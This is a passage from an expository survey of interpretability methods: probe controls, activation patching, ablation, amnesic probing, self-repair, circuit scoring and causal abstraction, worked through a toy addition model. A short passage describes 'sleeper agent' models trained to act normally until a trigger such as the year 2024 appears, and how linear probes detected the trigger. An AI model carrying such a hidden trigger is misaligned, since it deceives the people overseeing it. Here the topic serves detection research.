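This control can also miss computation that the model did perform. A linear probe can get the sum from the digit embeddings, so the conditional information about the sum is zero even if the model computed it. The same method would detect the computation for the odd-or-even question, because a linear probe gets no information about the answer from the digits. It therefore helps to test for a property that the permitted decoders can't already get from the input.

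### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the people's emotions. A scan covers so many small volumes of tissue that some will match almost any pattern by chance, and the standard analyses of the time often did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It reports that interpretability methods often produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which can't contain any learned mechanism.

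Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many random versions of the network. If N is the number of random versions and k of them score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on BERT with 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, explained about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had run. When the researchers kept those embeddings and randomised the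 layers above them, probes at the last layer still explained about 38 per cent. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, clearly so towards the end, but most of what they could find came from the embeddings.

This control is the most likely to catch the probe that adds two copied digits, since random layers often pass along much of their input. But failing it doesn't show that a layer lacks the information, because the test measures what training added beyond what was already easy to read from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the BERT layers that failed the part-of-speech test may well contain part-of-speech information.

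### Simple probes or powerful ones

Most researchers have preferred simple probes, on the ground that a powerful one may learn the task instead of finding what is in the activation. Pimentel and colleagues think this is backwards. Any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(h; m) ≥ Ent(m) − the probe's average loss in bits

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. On this view, the distinction between learning the task and finding the information is false. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because it rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

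The two camps also disagree about how to interpret the same errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labelled words in company names, such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining two clues, the final "s" and the capital letter, in a way that ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more powerful MLP was more accurate overall, and so less likely to mislead.

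*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem with control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that an activation can't contain the answers to a random task. That assumption looks doubtful, because the activation usually contains the identity of the word, which alone determines the random tag.

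Pimentel and colleagues would be right to favor powerful probes if the goal were to estimate mutual information, but their own results show how far practice is from that goal. They trained the strongest probes they could on BERT and on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as those vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was slightly lower for BERT, because the probes had limited data to learn from. They were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and they say the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Hewitt and colleagues conclude, more convincingly, that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing.

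Usable information makes the choice of probe part of the claim. A linear probe tests the hypothesis that the model stores the sum in a linear form, and an MLP tests a weaker hypothesis. Researchers still use the measure this way, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to what later models can use from a representation. For a record of reasoning, what matters is what the rest of the network uses. The later layers are much more powerful than a linear probe, so the probe can miss things that they use. The layers are also fixed, whereas a researcher trains the probe for one purpose. Even a linear probe can therefore find a direction that no later layer uses, and no choice of the probe family V solves both problems.

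### Properties the task did not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) directly tested whether models encode only the information their task requires. The researchers trained models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups for tense, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

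The probes did almost equally well on both kinds of model. For one typical design, accuracy was 82.8 per cent on the models trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent on the others. Much of this accuracy came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, which was still above chance and nearly the same for both kinds of model.

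The result was even cleaner on an artificial task, in which a model had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was pure noise, but a probe could still tell well above chance which strings contained it. Smaller models kept less of this information, which suggests that training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard anything. These were small recurrent networks, and the study did not include transformers, but the result doesn't seem specific to recurrent networks, and current models have far more capacity. A model that has memorised its answers could easily contain a decodable 7 as well.

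### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on recorded activity, usually from brain scans, and draw conclusions about what the brain represents. They infer that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call this "the decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because a classifier may use information that is in the recording but that the brain itself can't use. They suggest connecting the decoded patterns to the subject's behaviour instead of relying on the classifier's success alone.

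Some results from neuroscience look stronger than this criticism suggests. Sion describes a 2007 experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a junction in a maze. The location they decoded moved ahead of the rat, first along one route and then along another. The rat's current position doesn't explain this signal, since the rat was standing still or had not yet reached those places. But the recording alone can't show whether the rat was comparing the routes or whether the activity affected its choice.

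The equivalent result would be weaker in a language model, whose prompt already contains every route. But with a network, unlike a rat, researchers can randomise the weights and run it again, change only one line of the maze, and record every activation. Ritchie and colleagues' objection still applies after these controls, since none of them shows that the network uses what the probe finds.

### What a passed test licenses

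Most of these methods date from 2016 to 2021, when researchers were looking for grammar in models far smaller than today's. Researchers still use linear probes, with most of the same caution. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, look at trends across layers, and check that results hold for different random seeds and data splits. They also want a causal test before anyone claims that the model uses the decoded information. Amnesic probing, for example, removes that information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

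Researchers have also adapted the controls to reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of thought will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled-label versions, by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

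When a probe passes such controls, a researcher can conclude that this kind of decoder can recover information about the property on this distribution of inputs. Other inputs need further testing, since the truth probes failed on negated sentences. A failed probe supports an even weaker conclusion, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't decode.

This limited conclusion is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. A simple linear probe, built from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", scored over 99 per cent at separating prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. But the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many other directions would have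 separated them too. The probe was useful for detecting the trigger, but its success was no evidence that the direction it used represented danger.

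## Causal necessity and sufficiency

A probe can find a value in a model's internal state, such as a 7, that the model never uses to produce its answer, such as a 9. To learn whether the answer depends on the 7, a researcher has to change the activation while the model is running and check whether the answer changes. In a removal test, the researcher removes the state, or only the 7 in it, from a normal run. If the model then stops printing 9, the state is causally necessary. In a restoration test, the researcher corrupts a run and then restores only the original state. If the 9 returns, the state is causally sufficient.

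### Patching between two runs

The usual way to run both tests is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method using a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key respect. For example, the clean prompt could be 3 + 4 + 2, with the answer 9, and the corrupted prompt 5 + 4 + 2, with the answer 11. Copying a state from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer 9. Copying the original state into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for that answer.

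Researchers often measure the effect by the logit difference D, which here is the model's score for the token 9 minus its score for 11. The share of the original behaviour that a patch restores is

R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, R is 6/8, or 0.75. R is 1 if the patched model behaves as it did in the clean run and 0 if it behaves as it did in the corrupted run. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that R can also fall outside this range. It can exceed 1, for instance, if the patch restores a component that raises the score for 9 but not one that normally lowers it. The choice of measure also affects the result. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) attributed much more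 importance to the last token of the subject's name when it measured the probability of the answer than when it measured the logit difference.

A state can pass one test and fail the other. With 5, 4 and 2 as the corrupted prompt, restoring the 7 was sufficient because the third digit was still 2. If the corrupted prompt is 5, 4 and 6 instead, the 7 is still necessary in the clean run, but restoring it alone gives 7 + 6 = 13 rather than 9. Sufficiency therefore depends on how much else the researcher has corrupted.

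Late states pass restoration tests too easily. Restoring the last layer's activation at the final position always brings back the 9, since the network computes its output from there. Heimersheim and Nanda give a subtler example of a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", so a researcher who relied on restoration would miss the head, even though the neuron can't work without it. Removal tests would find both, because the model needs both the head and the neuron to produce "Prize".

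### What to put in place of a state

Ablating a state, or removing it, means replacing it with another vector, because later layers need some input. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, but zero has no special meaning in the network, and later layers may rely on the state's usual value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the state's average over a set of reference inputs. Resampled ablation substitutes the state from another input, and researchers usually repeat it with several inputs because the results of single substitutions vary a lot.

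Mean and resampled ablation remove only information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference problem ends in 2, the replacement keeps any information the original state had about the 2. Researchers can therefore target the intermediate sum without removing other information, such as the fact that the prompt contains digits.

But an average isn't always neutral. Two random digits add up to 9 on average, so if the model stores sums along a line, mean ablation in effect replaces the 7 with a 9, and the model prints 11. In other cases, no input produces the average state. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites the possible case of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their average is at the circle's centre.

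### Removing a single property

A state that holds the 7 may hold many other things. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced, tries to remove one property and leave the rest intact. It starts with a linear probe for the property. If the probe finds the property along a direction w of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

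h′ = h − (w · h) w

The probe now receives the same input regardless of the property's value. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so the researcher trains a new one on what is left and removes its direction too. The researcher repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, each probe has one direction per value, and each round removes all of them.

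Elazar and colleagues removed selected directions from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. It predicted correctly 94 per cent of the time when the word was visible in the input and nothing was removed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the commonest label (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
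|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations far more often than chance, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed word prediction (p = 0.871). A sample of six can reveal only a very strong correlation, so the individual cases are better evidence than the overall figure.

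The strongest evidence that BERT uses a property is for coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered its accuracy at predicting a hidden word by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. Accuracy fell by 74 points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but by only 9 for nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Harding requires this kind of specific damage before concluding that a system was using a property.

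### When removal changes nothing

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, despite the results in the table. When Elazar and colleagues removed them from middle layers, with the target word hidden, predictions got somewhat worse, so BERT may have finished using the information before the last layer. Later layers can also recover what an earlier removal took out. When the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on subsequent layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The method removes only what linear probes can find at a single layer, and later layers may be able to rebuild the property from what remains.

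Removal tests also have a problem because they rely on David Lewis's idea that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers use this idea without allowing for its known difficulties. In a standard example, which philosophers call a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a removal test implies that neither rock broke it. Similarly, if a model adds in two steps and also looks up a memorised answer, and either route is enough to print 9, then removing the 7 changes nothing even though the 7 contributed.

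Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, only hers breaks the bottle, and Billy's is a backup. This is called preemption, and it also happens in language models. Wang and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others that don't normally copy the name began to do so.

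McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they compared its direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the answer's score, with the total effect of removing it. The total effect was usually smaller, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some feedforward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the removed layer's direct effect. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause.

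Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the score even rose after the removal. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size amplifies everything that is left, even without a backup component.

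Layers also compensate for one another in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added, on nearly every token. The reversal is larger when the previous layer added more. Removing a layer would therefore also weaken the correction that normally follows it, which would make the layer look less important than it was.

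Such redundancy probably doesn't often hide a cause completely, because self-repair is usually partial. If other components make up for 70 per cent of a head's contribution, the remaining 30 per cent still shows. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where separate contributions usually add up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) has since reported OR gates, in which either of two inputs is enough, among the components that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name. But a head and its backup also behave like an OR gate, so these gates may not involve two causes acting at once. A null result therefore rules out little more than a contribution that nothing else could replace.

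Restoration is better at finding redundant routes. If the researcher corrupts both the two-step route and the memorised one, restoring either brings back the 9. Mueller recommends combining the two approaches by removing active components and activating inactive ones. However, restoration identifies whatever could have produced the answer, including a backup that did nothing on this occasion, so it picks out Billy's rock as readily as Suzy's.

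A removal test on the final answer can miss links in the middle of a chain, so a record of every link requires testing effects on intermediate states. Mueller borrows a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an early state in a network can determine a later one that the answer depends on and still make no difference to the answer. Earlier work had traced the way the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists to an internal feature for "next in the sequence", without showing where that feature came from. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, instead of on the output, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences.

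### When removal changes the answer

Dependency labels, which mark grammatical roles such as subject and object, may not be the most important property in the table, even though removing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent. The procedure removed 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer. This fully restored BERT's accuracy after the removal of coarse parts of speech, but restored it only to 74 per cent after the removal of dependency labels, so the procedure had evidently destroyed other information too.

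A state can also be necessary for reasons other than the content a researcher is studying. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) discusses a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". The model was compiled from a written program, so its workings are known exactly. One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the model fails. Resampled ablation replaces them with the identical positions from another input, and the model works as before. If a probe had also found the letters in that connection, a researcher who used zero ablation could easily have concluded that the model needed the letters from there.

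An intervention can push the network into a state that it never normally enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid when patching only part of a state. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first value from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin. They also measured departures from the normal range in three common intervention methods applied to real models.

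What the network does in such a state may have little to do with its usual computation. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

where h₁ to h₄ are the four numbers in the state. This is 0 for every normal input of either class. To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value rises to 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the researcher predicted, but only through a unit that plays no part in recognising a real A. In the same way, a removal could break an answer by switching on something harmful instead of by taking away something useful. Zero vectors are an obvious risk here, including for latent thoughts, which Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics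 Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested by zeroing them one at a time.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for ways to detect this problem. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, these interventions tended to produce states closer to normal ones than the other successful interventions did, so checking the distance from normal states was not a reliable way to detect them. A better method was to force later neurons back into the ranges they occupy in ordinary runs and measure how much of the effect survived. This worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its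 range and only the combination was unusual.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share reached about 30 per cent for one method on subject–verb agreement. For that method, the researchers first rule out the directions the model most likely uses, then search for another direction that changes the answer. The danger therefore seems greatest for interventions that researchers optimise to succeed, although Liu and Chen's check could have missed the less visible kind of pathway.

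### Scoring a whole circuit

Tests on single states don't show whether a researcher has found all the states that matter. Research on circuits addresses this problem. A circuit is a subset of a network's components meant to account for its performance on some task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small picks "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name.

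They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set of components, let F be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when only those components work normally and mean ablation replaces the rest.

- The circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if the two still match after the same damage, so that |F(M ∖ K) − F(C ∖ K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components that a researcher might remove from both.
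- It is minimal if it contains nothing idle. For each component v there must be some K such that removing v as well as K from the circuit makes a large difference to F.

"Faithful" here requires only that the circuit match the model's performance, which is a much weaker condition than in "faithful record". Suppose the addition model computes the 7 and then adds the 2, which puts the score for 9 ahead of the score for 11 by 4. The model also has a memorised answer that becomes active only if this two-step route fails, and then gives a lead of 3. A circuit that contains only the two-step route is perfectly faithful, because F(M) and F(C) are both 4. If that route is removed from both, the model still has a lead of 3 from the memorised answer, while the circuit has a lead of 0. The circuit's incompleteness is therefore 3 − 0 = 3, and adding the memorised answer to the circuit reduces it to 0.

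Wang and colleagues' circuit was closer to complete than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only some of them. Completeness also differs from what a record of reasoning requires, because such a record leaves out any fallback that had no influence on the run.

The scores depend heavily on how researchers ablate the model. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small, reasonable changes. Ablating the connections between components instead of the components themselves raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. The score fell when they used resampled ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only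 those outside the circuit.

Even the order of averaging affected the score. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging the differences first gives a recovery of 2/2.05, or about 98 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538 per cent, because the second prompt scores 1,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and wide variation even among typical ones, so a circuit with a good average can still match the model poorly on many individual inputs.

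Some of this variation is noise, but Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation also changes the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that determine this. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only the choice between names. A researcher studying the addition model would likewise have to decide whether the reasoning to be explained includes recognising that the prompt calls for addition.

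## Counterfactual sensitivity

If a researcher removes the 7 from the model's internal state and the model stops printing 9, then the output depended on something in that state, but perhaps not on the 7. To find out, the researcher can write a different number into the state, predict exactly which wrong answer should follow, and check whether the model prints it.

Counterfactual sensitivity combines that prediction with a condition on the state itself. Write s(a, b, c) for the value that a decoder finds in the state on a given problem, and y(a, b, c; s ← m′) for the answer that the model prints when a researcher sets this value to m′. For all digits, the test requires

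s(a, b, c) = a + b

y(a, b, c; s ← m′) = m′ + c

The first line requires the state to follow the premises, but the state must stay the same if only the last digit changes. The second line requires the answer to follow the state. Researchers also test whether editing the prompt changes latent thoughts, and whether editing a verbal reading and converting it back into an activation changes answers.

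A model that has memorised its answers but also computes a sum it never uses meets the first condition but fails the second. The reverse is also possible, because a researcher might change the answer by altering a part of the state that no input ever changes.

Testing the first condition requires pairs of inputs that differ in one premise and in as little else as possible. Sion built such pairs for the maze experiments. The two mazes in a pair differed in which of two unchosen routes led onward, but the model chose the same route in both mazes and had identical vectors for the two routes it did not choose. A decoder that saw only the choice and those vectors would give the same answer for both mazes, so it could be right about at most one. To score above 50 per cent, a decoder needed a state that changed with the premise. Sion's decoder did not score clearly above 50 per cent (p = 0.18).

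The second condition is stricter than causal necessity. If a researcher replaces the state with one for 8 and the model prints 4 instead of 10, the state was necessary, because the answer is no longer 9, but it fails the second condition. A state that only keeps the signal within range would also fail, because it is the same on every problem and copying it from another run leaves the answer at 9. The stricter test can miss real causes, though. If a memorised answer also contributes to the output, the model may still print 9 after the 8 is inserted, even though the state contributes too.

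### One interchange, step by step

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the researcher predicts the model's answer beforehand. Suppose the base problem is 3 + 4 + 2 and the source problem is 6 + 2 + 5, whose answer is 13. The researcher takes the state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum in the source run, which should be 8, and patches it into the base run. If the state holds that sum and the model uses it, the model adds the base problem's 2 and outputs 10.

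The source problem should end in a different digit from the base problem. If it ended in 2, its own answer would be 10, and a state that already held the final answer would pass as well. With a 5, the printed number helps to identify what the state carried:

| Model prints | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|
| 10 | The sum of the first two digits, or both digits not yet added |
| 9 | Nothing that the later layers use |
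| 13 | The final answer |
| 12 | Only the first digit (6 + 4 + 2) |
| 7 | Only the second digit (3 + 2 + 2) |

Any other number suggests that the intervention damaged the computation.

### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

A single success could be luck. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines what it takes for a whole network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The algorithm here has five variables: the three digits, m and y. The network has thousands, one for each number in its activations. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables and a map that translates the group's activations into the variable's values. The alignment ignores the remaining network variables.

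The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can be done in either order. Changing the activations and translating the result must give the same values as translating the change first and making it in the algorithm. In symbols, if τ translates states and ω translates interventions, then for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i)

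Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base input and only the second matches in the source input, so the correct output for both is "false". If the researcher copies the result for the first pair from the source run into the base run, neither pair counts as matching, and the network should output "true". A state that carried only the source's final answer could not produce that output, because the source's answer was "false".

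Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. For the addition problem, with n pairs of base problems (a, b, c) and source problems (a′, b′, c′), it is

IIA = (1/n) × the number of pairs for which y(a, b, c; s ← s(a′, b′, c′)) = a′ + b′ + c

The score depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. If every source is identical to its base, the score equals the model's ordinary accuracy. With random digits, the two problems have the same intermediate sum 6.7 per cent of the time, so a model that adds correctly without using the state would still score 6.7 per cent. For a variable with two equally common values, it would score about 50 per cent.

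*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) equates an accuracy of 100 per cent with exact abstraction and anything lower with approximate abstraction. Strictly, this requires testing every possible interchange. In the shapes example, three kinds of shape in four places give 81 inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs, which a computer can check in full. When the inputs are ordinary sentences, researchers have to sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the score as a graded measure of faithfulness, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's call to judge faithfulness by degree instead of yes or no. Geiger and colleagues add that some inputs may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while others matter less.

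### Finding the subspace

Copying an entire activation moves everything in it, and a network rarely reserves particular neurons for a single variable. Geiger and colleagues give the example of two values stored across two neurons in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron then contains a mixture of both values, but rotating the coordinates back separates them. If the intermediate sum lies along a direction v of length 1, a researcher can replace only that part of the state:

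h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

If v · h equals the sum, its value is 8 in the source run and 7 in the base run, so the researcher adds one unit along v to the base run's h and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If a variable is encoded along several directions, the researcher replaces the component along each one.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the directions by training a rotation matrix. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many directions each variable may occupy. The rotation matrix expresses the activation in new coordinates, the first few of which are supposed to hold the variable. For many pairs of problems, the researcher replaces those coordinates in one problem's activation with the other's, rotates back, runs the remaining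 layers and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the predicted output more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on pairs not used in training.

A probe is trained to predict a label, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained to change the network's output. The DAS result is therefore more relevant to what the network uses, but the search will also use any way of producing the predicted answer.

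### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps other than rotations. Geiger and colleagues deliberately include non-linear maps, in case some variables are not stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues prove that the concept becomes trivial if the map can be any invertible function, because every algorithm is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task. This result holds under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have states that lead to each possible output.

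To see roughly why, suppose a model has memorised all thousand answers and never adds. If its activation is different for every problem, a complicated enough map can recognise the problem 3, 4 and 2 and label its activation "7". When the researcher swaps in an 8, the map has to convert "8, with everything else from 3, 4 and 2" back into an activation. No real problem produces this combination, so the map can assign it any unused activation from which the later layers print 10, and every interchange succeeds only because the map does the addition.

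Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing the right name, as in "John gave a drink to Mary". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

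This repeats the dispute over simple and powerful probes, and the obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as expected if they were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but cannot justify it formally. They also note that even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so these maps may be learning part of the task too.

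The restriction is a problem if networks store some variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of this in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences seem to store variables this way. The lack of known examples is only somewhat reassuring, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss such variables. A linearly stored variable can also span more than one direction. If a model stored the intermediate sum as an angle, for example, a researcher would need to swap two directions at once.

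Testing the map on new inputs can show whether it has only memorised its examples, provided that the inputs contain elements that were absent from training. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on unseen sentences that contained familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. For the addition problem, holding out whole digits would therefore be better than holding out random problems. A researcher could train the map without any problem that contains an 8, then check whether it gives 9 for 8 + 1.

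Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, as they do with probes.

### Several explanations at once

Even a simple linear map can fit several algorithms. Suppose a layer holds the three digits along separate directions and the next layer adds all three in one step, so the model never computes an intermediate sum. A researcher who believes that the model adds the first two digits first can choose the direction halfway between those for a and b. Swapping in the 8 raises each of the two stored digits by a half, from 3 and 4 to 3.5 and 4.5, and the model prints 10 as predicted. A colleague who believes that the model adds the last two digits first can choose the direction halfway between those for b and c. Both algorithms will score 100 per cent, although the model follows neither order.

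In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. The researchers tested two and found 159 ways to align them with the network, including some for each algorithm, all with perfect interchange accuracy.

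They also tried the opposite approach, finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. In the same network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and each had more than 500 consistent interpretations on average. Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one.

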